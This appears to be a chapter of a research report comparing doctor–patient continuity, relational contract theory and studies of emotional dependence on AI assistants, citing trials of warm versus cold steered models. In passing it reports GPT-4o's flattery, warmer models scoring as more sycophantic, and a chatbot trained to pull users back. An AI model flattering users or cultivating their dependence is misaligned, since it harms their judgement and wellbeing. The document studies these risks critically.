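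In *Patient–doctor continuity and diagnosis of cancer*, Ridd, Santos Ferreira and colleagues (2015) looked for delays in diagnosis in the records of about 18,500 patients in England with breast, bowel or lung cancer. They identified the GP who first recorded a possible symptom, then calculated that GP's share of the patient's visits before and after that consultation. A share 10 percentage points higher before the consultation was associated with a 2% longer wait for a bowel cancer diagnosis and a 1% longer wait for a lung cancer diagnosis. A share 10 points higher afterwards was associated with a 2% shorter wait for both.

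This pattern did not appear for breast cancer. Most of those patients came with a lump or another high-risk sign, and GPs referred 87% of them the same day, so a familiar doctor had little opportunity to attribute the symptom to something harmless.

These differences are small. Half of the bowel cancer patients were diagnosed within 80 days, and 2% of 80 days is less than two days. The shorter waits may also partly reflect reverse causation, since a patient who waits longer for a diagnosis has more time to see other doctors. Still, the pattern makes sense, because familiarity can hinder a doctor's first interpretation of a symptom but help the same doctor notice a few weeks later that a cough has not gone away. Ridd and colleagues advise GPs to be careful about dismissing symptoms in patients they know well, and to follow up uncertain symptoms themselves.

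### When the doctor leaves

Closures and retirements allow a cleaner comparison, because the patient has not chosen to change doctors. *Discontinuity in Care* (Simonsen, Skipper and colleagues, 2019) compared 811,649 Danes whose practice closed with 877,547 similar people whose practice closed three years later. The new GPs received the patients' records automatically, and patients visited no more often than before. Yet the rate at which patients started treatment rose by about 50% for a common type of blood pressure drug, 25% for a diabetes drug and 20% for cholesterol drugs. The estimated increase was 25 to 100 extra patients starting treatment for every 10,000 who went through a closure.

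The new GPs were younger on average, so they might simply have prescribed more. To check this, Simonsen and colleagues estimated each GP's usual style from patients who had switched doctors before the closures. In this analysis, cholesterol treatment rose by 24%, and about 20 of those percentage points came from the change of doctor itself. Niels Skipper, one of the researchers, says in Aarhus University's *Getting a new physician could be good for your health* that the patient "is being looked at with fresh eyes" and that the old doctor may have overlooked some problems.

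Patients' use of emergency care also rose by 5–10%, which Simonsen and colleagues suggest may be a response to losing a doctor who knew them. Putting more people on cholesterol drugs does not necessarily reduce heart attacks, although these diseases often go untreated and treatment is generally worthwhile.

The closure study doesn't necessarily contradict the other Danish result, in which people with a short attachment to their clinic died more often, because the two studies measured different outcomes. People who change clinics by choice may also do so because they have moved, become ill or fallen out with their doctor, and those reasons could affect the results. Anders Prior, who led the study of 4.5 million people, says the team still wants to find out why patients change. A closure largely removes this problem because patients don't choose to leave, but the closure study's result applies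 to a single change, not to constant changes over a lifetime.

It is less clear how long the fresh look lasts. In Denmark, the higher rate of new treatment continued through the two years of follow-up. *The Effects of Resigning GPs on Patient Healthcare Utilization* reports a briefer effect. New diagnoses jumped in the first three months after a GP left, by 46% for heart failure. They commonly declined after that, and for 12 of the 20 conditions studied they fell below their earlier level.

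The effect did not appear in southern Sweden, where patients already see several doctors. Ellegård, Kjellsson and Monsees (2025), in *Left by a Trusted Physician and Colleague*, followed 21,737 patients whose main GP left a group practice. These patients had seen that GP at about seven visits in ten, so other doctors in the practice had often examined them too. Losing the GP barely changed their use of care, and neither cancer diagnoses nor treatment for chronic illness rose. The researchers think that regularly seeing several doctors may be part of the reason. If so, patients can get a fresh look without losing the doctor who knows them, which is also the reasoning behind second opinions as a safeguard for users of AI assistants.

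### Dependence on clinicians

These studies show little about dependence, because the usual measures cannot distinguish it from good care. A man who sees the same GP every week for reassurance and makes no decision about his health without asking has a continuity score of 1. The main outcomes are deaths, hospital admissions and emergency visits, none of which would show that he had lost confidence in his own judgement.

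The rise in emergency care after GPs left in Denmark fits the idea that some patients cope less well without their usual doctor. In Sweden, use of care changed little even among patients who had seen their main GP most consistently, so losing one doctor seems manageable when the practice, the records and some familiar staff remain. But use of care doesn't directly measure how abandoned or anxious patients felt.

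Reliance on a doctor can also be useful. Hetlevik and colleagues found that the link between continuity with a GP and fewer emergency admissions was strongest among people with the least education, with no clear link among graduates. This may be because less educated patients depend more on their GP to organise their care. That reliance helps them get care they would struggle to arrange alone, and taking it away could harm them.

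Psychotherapists tend to address a client's reliance on them more openly than general practitioners do. They may discuss it as part of therapy, and they often agree with the client on how and when treatment will end. Neither general practice nor a subscription to an assistant has a planned ending of this kind.

### What carries over to assistants

Cross-session memory gives an assistant a form of informational continuity. It can recall that a user takes blood thinners or had a miscarriage last year, if the user has shared this and the settings let it keep such facts. The Norwegian results suggest that shared records could account for a fair part of what patients gain from continuity, and an assistant can offer some of that benefit.

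But the Danish closures show that having the information is not enough. The old doctor had the same file as the new one, and often knew more, yet left some illnesses untreated. An assistant that draws on three years of notes may be more like the old doctor than the new one. Switching to a newer model does not necessarily provide a fresh assessment if the model inherits the same description of the user. A conversation with memory turned off would provide one, but without some facts that matter.

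A doctor can also check a patient's account against blood tests, hospital letters, a physical examination and what a worried husband says. An assistant depends mostly on the user's own account, plus any files or apps the user has connected. If a user describes her exhaustion as laziness for a year, the assistant's notes may repeat that description dozens of times without including a blood test that might point to a medical cause.

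Sandvik and colleagues cite the physician Ian McWhinney's description of continuity as an implicit contract in which the GP takes personal responsibility for a patient's medical needs. Doctors also have years of clinical training, a regulator that can stop them from practising, and colleagues who can notice their mistakes when they see the same patient. No individual at an AI company takes personal responsibility for a particular user's care. This difference matters most for follow-up, where a familiar doctor seemed to help in the cancer study. A GP can book another appointment and ring the patient who misses it, while an assistant usually waits for the user to mention the cough again.

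The harms of continuity are therefore more likely than the benefits to carry over to assistants. If continuity did lower mortality, it did so through trained people who could examine, prescribe and refer, and there is no reason to expect the same from years of conversation with an assistant. The habit of interpreting each new complaint in light of old ones, which is one of the harms, requires only a stored history and a tendency to rely on it. Nobody has shown that this habit makes assistants miss illnesses, but both conditions for it are present.

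The indices are easy to apply to assistants, though a high score may mean something different. Suppose a man had ten worries last month and took seven to an assistant, two to his sister and one to a friend. His Bice-Boxerman index is 0.49, the same as for the patient with three doctors. A health service would generally want that patient's score to rise. But if the man's score rose to 1 because he took every worry to the assistant, his sister and friend would no longer hear about any of them.

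## What does relational contract theory predict about long relationships with an assistant?

Like a family doctor and a patient, companies that trade with each other for years depend on unwritten promises that no court would enforce. Since the 1960s, legal scholars and economists have studied why companies usually keep these promises. Much of their answer is that each side expects to need the other again. They also explain how a bond that keeps both parties honest can leave one of them open to exploitation.

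### Promises that nobody enforces

Stewart Macaulay, a law professor in Wisconsin, interviewed 68 business people and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms for *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963). He used "contract" to mean careful planning for what might go wrong, together with legal penalties for breaking the deal. Most large companies planned their important deals, but they often ignored the plan when something did go wrong. A buyer who cancelled an order legally owed the seller its expenses and lost profit. But all ten purchasing agents who discussed cancellation expected to pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel, and all 17 sales staff said they often had to accept those terms. One law firm with more than 40 lawyers and a large commercial practice took only about six contract disputes to trial in a year.

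Other penalties took the place of legal ones. A supplier who let a customer down lost repeat orders, and purchasing agents gossiped about bad suppliers at trade meetings. Some buyers sent report cards to a supplier's top managers. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have known each other for 25 years. One agent said that anyone who wants to stay in business "must behave decently". Buyers also protected themselves by ordering the same item from two suppliers.

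Macaulay called the study preliminary, and machinery makers were over-represented, so it is weak evidence of how common these habits were. It is better evidence of the conditions that made them possible. Buyers could usually test what they had bought, for example by checking whether a machine part fit, and Macaulay notes that manufacturers seldom argued over questions of taste or judgement. Much of what people ask an assistant is a question of judgement, and a user who asks whether to leave her job may never find out if the advice was good.

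In *Essays on the Nature of Contract*, the legal scholar Ian Macneil (1979) looks for the social rules behind such dealings. He begins with a hunter who has 50 pounds of meat and a farmer who has 90 pounds of potatoes. Both gain if they swap 15 pounds of meat for 30 pounds of potatoes, but they will do so only if their society gives them some reason not to rob each other. The swap can also leave everyone else worse off, for example by exhausting the soil or the game. Likewise, a user and an AI company can both be content with an arrangement that leaves the user's family worse off.

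Macneil's *The New Social Contract* (1980) sets out the norms of continuing exchange, which Campbell's *Ian Macneil and the Relational Theory of Contract* discusses as discrete and relational norms. Under discrete norms, which suit a single purchase, people follow the plan and are held to what they agreed. Relational norms matter more as dealings continue. Under these, each party should keep to a role the other can rely on, try to preserve the relationship, and settle conflicts in a way that lets it continue. Macneil also expected all contracts to involve reciprocity, flexibility and restraint in the use of power.

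When the parties to a single purchase disagree, they look at what they signed. *Transaction-Cost Economics* (Williamson, 1979) summarises Macneil's view that parties to a relational contract look at the whole relationship as it has developed, and that any original agreement may count for little. Someone who has used an assistant daily for two years has accepted terms of service that typically let the company change or withdraw features, but may also have learned from those two years to expect its manner and abilities to stay the same.

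### How an open choice narrows to one partner

The economist Oliver Williamson explained why the identity of a trading partner comes to matter. A manufacturer that needs a component can at first choose among many suppliers. The winner then buys special machinery, and its staff learn what this customer wants. When the contract comes up for renewal, no outsider can compete on equal terms. The supplier is also tied to the manufacturer, because its machinery is worth much less to anyone else. Open competition has become what Williamson calls a bilateral monopoly, with one realistic buyer and one realistic seller. Williamson (1985) named this change "the fundamental transformation". His Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), adds that the bond can also develop during the contract, as people learn by doing.

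Some of the investment is in people. Williamson cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who watched a factory in Hungary fail for a year to make one flawless light bulb on a machine identical to one that worked well in Germany. Long-standing partners also develop a shared shorthand and can leave much unsaid. During the Napoleonic Wars, when trade with Britain was illegal on the Continent, an English manufacturer kept receiving orders from a German firm in letters signed with only a first name or not signed at all. The manufacturer recognized the handwriting, filled the orders and was always paid.

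A user makes similar investments in an assistant. Suppose a translator has spent two years correcting an assistant's vocabulary, and it now responds correctly when she asks for "the usual tidy". A rival product would save her one more hour a month, but she would need 20 hours to get it to the same point. She would take 20 months to recover that time, so if she expects to change jobs in a year, she is right to stay with the worse assistant. Import tools can shorten the switch by moving the stored facts, but she would still have to learn the new assistant's quirks.

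The company has made no comparable investment in her. Training a model costs a great deal, but the same model serves everyone, so the company loses only one subscription if she leaves. A supplier that had built a factory for one customer would lose far more. Williamson's bond is therefore one-sided here, because she has more to lose than the company does.

Williamson's business partners had another protection. Employees who deal with a customer may refuse to help their firm exploit the letter of a contract, because their personal integrity is at stake. The translator lacks this protection because no one at the AI company deals with them.

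### When keeping a promise pays

Economists have turned these observations into a condition for when a promise is self-enforcing. Suppose two parties deal with each other every month. A party that keeps its promise gets v each month. If it breaks its promise, it gets a larger amount, d, in that month, but its partner stops trusting it and it gets only u in every later month. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the party puts on next month compared with this one. It is low if the party is impatient or the relationship will probably end soon.

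Keeping faith is worth v + δv + δ²v + …, which adds up to v/(1 − δ). Breaking faith is worth d now and u from next month on, or d + δu/(1 − δ). The party therefore keeps its promise if

v/(1 − δ) ≥ d + δu/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (d − v)/(d − u).

With v = 10, d = 25 and u = 6, δ must be at least 15/19, or about 0.79. If u falls to 2, δ need only be 15/23, or about 0.65. If δ is read as the chance that the relationship survives another month, 0.79 means that the parties expect about 4.7 months together, counting the present one, and 0.65 means about 2.9. A party with less to fall back on will therefore keep to the agreement even when it expects the relationship to be short.

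Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, use the same reasoning for bonuses. A firm promises to pay a worker extra for good work that both of them can recognise but no court could measure. Once the work is done, the firm is tempted to keep the money. The promise can hold only if

largest bonus − smallest bonus ≤ (S − F)/r,

where S is the total value that the two produce each year with trust, F is what they would produce under the best arrangement without it, and r is the interest rate. If trust adds £1,000 a year and r is 10%, bonuses can differ by up to £10,000. If the arrangement without trust improves until trust adds only £300, the limit drops to £3,000. A mediocre alternative can thus rule out a better relationship, just by making a break less painful.

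Ownership also matters, because a firm that owns what a worker makes can refuse to pay the bonus and still use the product. If the worker is instead an independent supplier who owns the product, the firm has to pay at least what it is worth elsewhere. With an assistant, the closest equivalent to that product is the accumulated history. A user with a usable copy can take it with her if the company lets her down.

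*Multilateral Contracting and the Employment Relationship* (Levin 2002) distinguishes bilateral contracts, in which workers stop cooperating only if the firm harms them personally, from multilateral contracts, in which they all stop if the firm breaks its word to any of them. Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.8, so that a gain of 1 in every future period is worth δ/(1 − δ) = 4 today. Ana's work adds 5 per period and requires a bonus of 12, while Ben's adds 2 and requires a bonus of 14. The firm's promise to Ana is credible on its own because her future work is worth 4 × 5 = 20, which is more than her bonus. Its promise to Ben is not, because his future work is worth only 4 × 2 = 8. If Ana would also stop cooperating when the firm cheated Ben, both promises are credible, because the combined future work is worth 20 + 8 = 28 and the bonuses total 26.

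A company with hundreds of millions of users hardly notices when one leaves. Users can put much pressure on it only by acting together, which requires them to see how it treats others. Levin describes how Microsoft in the 1980s and 1990s gave its long-serving temporary workers orange badges instead of blue ones and kept them out of the company picnic and social clubs, which made them less likely to feel betrayed when their assignments ended. Personalised assistants separate their users in a similar way, even if nobody planned it. Each user sees only her own conversations, so nobody else notices if the advice she gets slowly becomes worse, whereas everyone notices when a company withdraws a model. Levin's argument therefore suggests that users can punish sudden, public changes much more effectively than the slow, private ones that make up most longitudinal risks.

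### Fewer alternatives

A relationship becomes more stable when one party's alternatives get worse, but that party will also put up with more. Someone who gets 10 a month from a relationship and could get 6 elsewhere will leave if the partner takes more than 4. If the alternative is worth only 2, the partner can take nearly 8. An AI company could take more from its users through higher prices, more advertising or a cheaper and less careful model.

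When users and the company depend on each other, both have a reason to behave well. When only the users lose their alternatives, the company has less reason to do so, because its customers will stay even if it lets them down. With v = 10 and d = 25 for the company, the threshold changes as follows.

| What users do after the company breaks faith | What the company then earns per month (u) | Smallest δ at which it keeps faith |
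|---|---|---|
| Most leave | 2 | 0.65 |
| Some leave | 6 | 0.79 |
| Nearly all stay | 9 | 0.94 |
| All stay and pay as before | 10 | No value below 1 is enough |

The numbers are invented, but they show why loyalty is a poor measure of how well a company treats its users. Someone who has stayed with one assistant for three years may be getting excellent service or may no longer be able to do the work any other way, and retention data look the same in both cases.

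Users may also misjudge the company's position. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) examines a relationship in which only one party, the principal, knows how good its alternatives are. If the principal has the bargaining power, it wants to win trust in its promises by making its alternatives look worse than they are, and then break those promises. An AI company knows how much it costs to keep an old model running and when a replacement will be ready, but its users have to guess, so they cannot easily tell how far to trust a promise to keep the model.

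For ordinary tasks, most people can still find several good assistants, and some use more than one, like buyers who keep two suppliers. Lock-in is probably strongest for people who value their long shared history with an assistant or its particular manner, such as those who use one as a companion.

### How long business relationships go wrong

*The Dark Side of Long-Term Relationships in Marketing Services* (Grayson and Ambler, 1999) surveyed clients of advertising agencies for signs that business relationships deteriorate with age. Earlier work had suggested three reasons why trust might help less in a long relationship: the client may feel that the adviser has lost objectivity, may expect more, or may suspect the adviser of taking advantage. Grayson and Ambler confirmed that long relationships work differently from short ones, but they could not establish which of these reasons was responsible.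 Clients who had been badly let down had probably already changed agencies, so a survey of current clients would tend to miss the worst cases.

Uzzi studied 23 dress companies in New York for *Social Structure and Competition in Interfirm Networks* (1997). Close partners trusted each other, shared detailed information and solved problems together, which helped the companies up to a point. But a company that dealt almost only with close partners heard less about what was happening elsewhere and could be in serious trouble if one of them left the business. The danger came from having too few looser ties, which suggests asking about a user's other sources of advice as well as the hours they spend with an assistant.

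Anderson and Jap make the stronger claim in *The Dark Side of Close Relationships* (2005), an article for managers, that the relationships that seem most stable can be the most vulnerable. They argue that trust gives people an opportunity to cheat and makes their partners less likely to look for cheating. This matters even if an assistant never cheats, because a user who has stopped checking its work will also miss honest mistakes.

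A relationship can also settle into an inferior routine without anyone behaving badly. Chassang's *Building Routines* (2010) mathematically models a relationship in which one party does not know at first which of the partner's actions can be useful. When results are poor, she cannot tell bad luck from laziness, so she has to withhold cooperation now and then, which harms both of them. As the two discover actions that work, they build a routine and the conflict subsides. Looking for further actions would bring back some of the harm, so at some point they may do better to stop. Early luck can therefore lead two identical pairs to different routines and leave one pair permanently worse off.

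Something similar could happen with an assistant. A user who found in her first week that it writes good summaries might spend two years asking for summaries and never ask it to argue against her, though the model might have become much better at arguing. But Chassang's mechanism depends on a conflict of interest that makes experimenting difficult, while this user could try something new in a minute, so habit explains her routine at least as well.

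### Who is the other party?

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied contract theory to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). Nobody can write a contract or a reward function that covers every situation. In their example, a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in its way. The reward doesn't account for the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker's contract doesn't cover vases either, but the worker walks around it because law and custom add unwritten terms to every job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems need some way to fill gaps as people do, by predicting what their community would approve of.

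Current assistants fill gaps much better than the robot, since they have learned from a huge amount of human writing and from written principles. But a human contract also depends on the self-enforcing condition, which requires a party that loses something when the relationship ends. When a user leaves, the model has no income to lose and no reputation of its own, so v, d and u have no values for it. Its behaviour towards someone who has used it for three years depends on its training, its instructions and what is in its memory. One benefit is that the model also has nothing to gain from a betrayal. But if developers train it to bring users back, as in the mental-health chatbot described earlier, they build the company's interest in the relationship into the model.

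The company does have something to lose, but it can change the price, model, memory system and rules on its own. The buyers in Wisconsin who cancelled an order knew they might need a favour from the same seller the next year. A user has no one to negotiate with and no favour to offer. She can complain, alone or with others, or leave.

Macneil's norms also fit the user's side poorly. An assistant is extremely flexible, accepting every change of plan without complaint, but it requires nothing in return. A user can be rude to it, disappear for six months and return to the same welcome. Between two businesses, that behaviour would have consequences, and those consequences help teach each side to consider the other.

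### When the assistant changes or disappears

Updates and shutdowns provide a rough test of these ideas. If people have invested in one particular assistant, they should object when it changes, even if the replacement is better by general standards. We would also expect the company to give in when enough of them object together and their business is worth more to it than the change.

In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role play. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that many users felt their companion was no longer the same individual, and that those who felt this were more likely to mourn it and to think less of the new version. Further experiments supported this link. In March the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February. In effect, it honoured an unwritten promise to existing users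 and offered new ones different terms, much as Levin would expect of a firm that wants to limit how far its old commitments extend.

The companion app Soulmate shut down in September 2023. For *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), Banks asked 58 users about the loss. Some were indifferent, while others grieved as they would for a person. Some tried to recreate their companion on another service. Williamson's theory would predict such attempts, because they save part of what the user has invested. However, people who volunteer for a survey about a lost companion are likely to be those who cared most.

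OpenAI's decisions about GPT-4o involved a general assistant and far more people. When the company launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users complained that the new model disrupted their work, and others said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying users, and Sam Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. By then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day, which is still 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

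Both decisions fit the multilateral version of the theory. In August the whole user base saw the change at once, and many people protested together. By February most had moved on, and those who remained had little power over the company, however much the model meant to them. A simpler possible explanation is that the company gave notice of the second retirement and offered better replacements. Two decisions by one company are too few to distinguish between these explanations, and nobody has published a comparison of how new and long-term users reacted.

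Continuity of information and continuity of the relationship usually go together, but the removal of GPT-4o in August separated them. ChatGPT kept its users' saved memories, so the new model had access to the same facts about them, which medicine calls informational continuity. But many users missed GPT-4o's manner and felt that they had lost the relationship. Relational contract theory doesn't account well for this kind of loss. The hours a translator needs to train a new assistant are a switching cost, but grief is not a switching cost of that sort, and a better offer from a competitor does not necessarily make up for it. Researchers can measure separation distress more directly through deactivation studies than through protests.

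Users' protests are also an unreliable guide to what a company should preserve. OpenAI had to correct GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, and some of the model's warmth may have been a milder form of the same tendency. A person can sincerely miss an assistant that was bad for them. Contract theory handles this case poorly because it generally takes each party's preferences as given. In the condition for keeping a promise, v is what the relationship is worth to the party. If a year of easy approval leads someone to value it more, v rises and the relationship becomes more stable without serving them any better.

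## Do people become emotionally dependent on an assistant?

Someone who grieves for a withdrawn assistant may have lost something that was good for them, or may have kept needing it after it stopped being good for them. Psychologists who study motivation distinguish liking, the pleasure a person gets from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or keep it going. The two usually rise and fall together, but a dependent person can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Researchers have seen this pattern in drug use and gambling and, in milder forms, in smartphone use.

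Suppose a widower talks to an assistant for half an hour every evening. In January he looks forward to it. By June he finds the conversations repetitive but feels restless on any evening without one. His usage log would show the same minutes in both months. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* also points out that similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance, or a central role in managing one's emotions.

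Dolan (2026) explains in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that classic attachment theory looks for four signs: a person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base from which to explore, and suffers when the two are apart. Small children are attached to their parents in this sense, and nobody considers that a disorder. Ordinary reliance needn't be a problem either. A man with failing sight who has an assistant read him his post would miss it badly if he lost it, and with good reason.

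### A month with a warm or a cold model

The best evidence on liking and wanting comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a study led by Hannah Rose Kirk. In spring 2025, her team recruited 2,028 adults who matched the British population in age, gender and race, and asked each to talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A third of the participants had already used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general assistants such as ChatGPT.

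The team varied how hard the model tried to form a relationship. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents that text as a long list of numbers. A steering vector is a fixed list of the same length, which researchers add to push the model's replies in a chosen direction:

h′ = h + λv,

where h is the model's own representation, v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. The team trained v on pairs of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding replies, then applied it to Llama-3.1-70B at doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At the top dose the model joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and acted as if it were invested in the user. At the bottom it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. A written instruction to be warm or cold would have been simpler, but users can talk a model out of an instruction. In simulated attempts, the steered model hardly budged.

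Participants in the month-long trial were randomly assigned a dose, a topic (personal matters or British policy), and a model with or without memory of their earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again a month later. They were also randomly assigned to conditions within their trial. Both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, but people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so comparisons between the trials are weaker than comparisons within either one.

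### Less liking, more wanting

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking models (the two positive doses) 11 points more engaging out of 100 than the relationship-avoiding ones (the two negative doses). By the twentieth session the advantage was 4 points. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session while those of the cold models rose by 0.19, which accounts for the change:

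11 − 19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 4.

So roughly half of the narrowing came from people coming to like the colder models more. The lines resemble those of the invented styles A and B, although they had not crossed by the end of the trial. At no stage did people find the warm models more helpful than the cold ones.

Wanting is harder to measure. The main indicator was how far people agreed each week with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement was 6 points higher with the warm models. It rose by about 2 points a week across all conditions, and slightly faster at higher doses. But people's sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster at higher doses, which one would not expect if a friendship were deepening.

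The rise in sadness came mainly from the last week, when finishing meant losing daily access rather than having a weekend off. It may therefore reflect a reaction to the ending more than a need that had grown over the month. This doesn't affect the comparison between warm and cold models, because everyone faced the same ending.

Two other measures point the same way. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were twice as high as after a single session, which implies a rate of about 28% in the single-session group, though this comparison was not randomized. Goodbye rates did not differ clearly between the warm and cold models on average, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model.

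Using a warm model for a month, rather than a cold one, also raised people's stated intention to seek AI companionship by 6 points. Repeated use seems to have mattered, since in the single-session trial the same difference was too small to distinguish from zero a month later.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at the moderate dose of warmth, 0.5, and were lower at 1, where the model may have seemed overfamiliar. Kirk's team also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 release corresponded to a dose of 0.28. On this evidence, developers who make an ordinary assistant somewhat warmer would move it towards the level at which users become most attached.

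However, warmth may not be the only cause. On tests of sycophancy, the model's score rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. Participants with a warmer model therefore probably also had a more sycophantic one, and we can't tell from the trial whether they came to miss the warmth or the sycophancy.

### How many people showed the pattern?

Averages can hide individuals who react in opposite ways. Kirk's team therefore looked at each person's own trend and sorted participants into four groups.

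| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The team calls it a signal of dependency formation when people want the AI more while liking it less, as 23.0% of participants did. That figure covers the whole sample, including people who discussed transport policy with the coldest model, and some people would show this pattern by chance. Wanting rose for 68.2% of participants and liking fell for 41.1%, so if the two were independent, about 28% would show both (0.682 × 0.411). The actual share was lower because liking and wanting still moved together in most people.

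The randomised comparison is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person showed the dependency-like pattern. (The match with the 23% is a coincidence.) One in 23 is about 4.3 percentage points, which would fit rates of roughly 25% with warm models and 21% with cold ones. The p-value was 0.025 on a one-sided test, which tests only for an increase. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

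The effect was stronger when people discussed personal matters with a warm model, as users of companion apps typically do. An additional one in 11 of them showed the pattern, compared with people who discussed policy with a cold model. Talking about personal matters also increased reliance, meaning the wish to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and to act on what it said. The gap in reliance between personal and policy conversations grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth.

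### No detectable benefit, and little effect of memory

If people wanted the warm models more because those models were good for them, some benefit should have appeared after a month. The team measured depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection before and after that month. Warm models improved people's mood slightly more than cold ones in the moment, but this advantage shrank over the weeks. At the end, the two groups had the same emotional health on average, and their social health differed by 0.04 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no difference.

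The estimate for emotional health was precise enough to rule out all but a very small difference between warm and cold models. It does not show that using an AI has no effect, since everyone in the trial used one. People who spent the month discussing personal topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with the single-session group, the personal-topics group looked no worse and the policy group looked a little better. The team suggests that personal conversations may have taken time from something more useful, but this relies on the comparison with the single-session group, which was not randomized.

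Giving the model memory made surprisingly little difference. Participants noticed the memory. When asked whether the AI remembered them, those whose model had memory gave 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for those whose model did not. Memory also made the AI seem slightly more like a friend and slightly more conscious. But it did not change how engaging people found the model or affect their health, and it had little effect on most other measures. One explanation is that a warm model can give people the impression that it remembers them. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a warm model were more likely to think it knew them.

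This is some evidence that users can become emotionally dependent through their own habits, even when the assistant has little stored information about them. It is weak evidence about products with long-term memory, because a month of ten-minute chats produces little to store. An assistant that has stored three years of details about someone's quarrels, illnesses and deadlines may be harder to leave.

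### Does heavier use cause dependence?

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. A companion study led by Jason Phang at OpenAI supplied the method for estimating time spent and the automatic classifiers for emotional cues.

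In a month-long study by Fang and colleagues, people who used a chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end, spent less time with others, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. Participants chose how long to use it, with daily averages ranging from 1 minute to nearly 28, so the link does not show that longer use caused these outcomes or that cutting down would prevent them.

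The researchers adjusted for how lonely participants were at the start, but that can't account for events later in the month. Suppose a participant's partner leaves in the second week, and she then talks to ChatGPT for twenty minutes a night and ends the month lonelier than she began it. The breakup caused both the long sessions and the loneliness, and the chatbot may even have helped. The researchers also first measured dependence after a week of use, when the average was a low 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. By then, anyone who had taken to the chatbot quickly might already have been both a heavy user and more dependent.

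On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less during the trial. Because the trial had no group without a chatbot, it is hard to tell whether chatbot use caused either change. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain both.

Even the comparison of voice and text is harder to interpret than the random assignment suggests. For the same amount of daily use, voice users were less dependent than text users. But the expressive voice also led people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. If mildly lonely people will chat by voice for six minutes, but only very lonely people will type for that long, then matching users by time compares mildly lonely voice users with very lonely text users, which makes voice look better than it is.

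The two trials' results also seem to conflict on personal conversations. In the ChatGPT trial, people assigned personal topics were less dependent than people who chose their own. In the British trial, people assigned personal topics became more reliant than people told to discuss policy. These comparison groups differ, because people who choose freely may talk about personal matters anyway, while people told to discuss policy mostly will not. Neither result shows that intimate conversation always makes people more dependent or always protects them.

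### Would people carry on if nobody paid them?

People who become dependent on a chatbot during a study will probably keep using it after the study stops asking them to. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) checked this in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 Americans recruited online to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle.

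There was no overall difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or the effect people thought the activity had on their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support in the first two weeks, but not on the last day. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also thought it affected their social lives more, generally for the better. These are correlations, though, and a standard measure of social health showed no corresponding change.

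Four weeks after the trial, 14 of 65 people in the Replika group (22%) had used the chatbot again, compared with 40 of 65 (62%) who had gone back to the word games. Only six were still using Replika. If Replika had created strong wanting in most people, its return rate would not have been lower than that of the word games.

Publishers design daily puzzles to be habit-forming, so this is a demanding comparison. But the result is evidence against any claim that three weeks with a companion app is enough to make an average person dependent. It is weaker evidence about a susceptible minority. If one in 23 people were affected, that would be only three or four of the 78 who completed the Replika condition, too few for this trial to detect. Also, unlike real users, the participants had not sought out a companion.

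Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues with a similarly mixed result. People who used a general chatbot for social and emotional purposes became more attached to it, but not more dependent on it. This is compatible with the British trial, where the evidence was about sadness and intentions on the final day. People can be sad that something is over and still get on with their lives, and nobody has shown that such intentions lead to months of use.

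### Signs of dependence in real conversations

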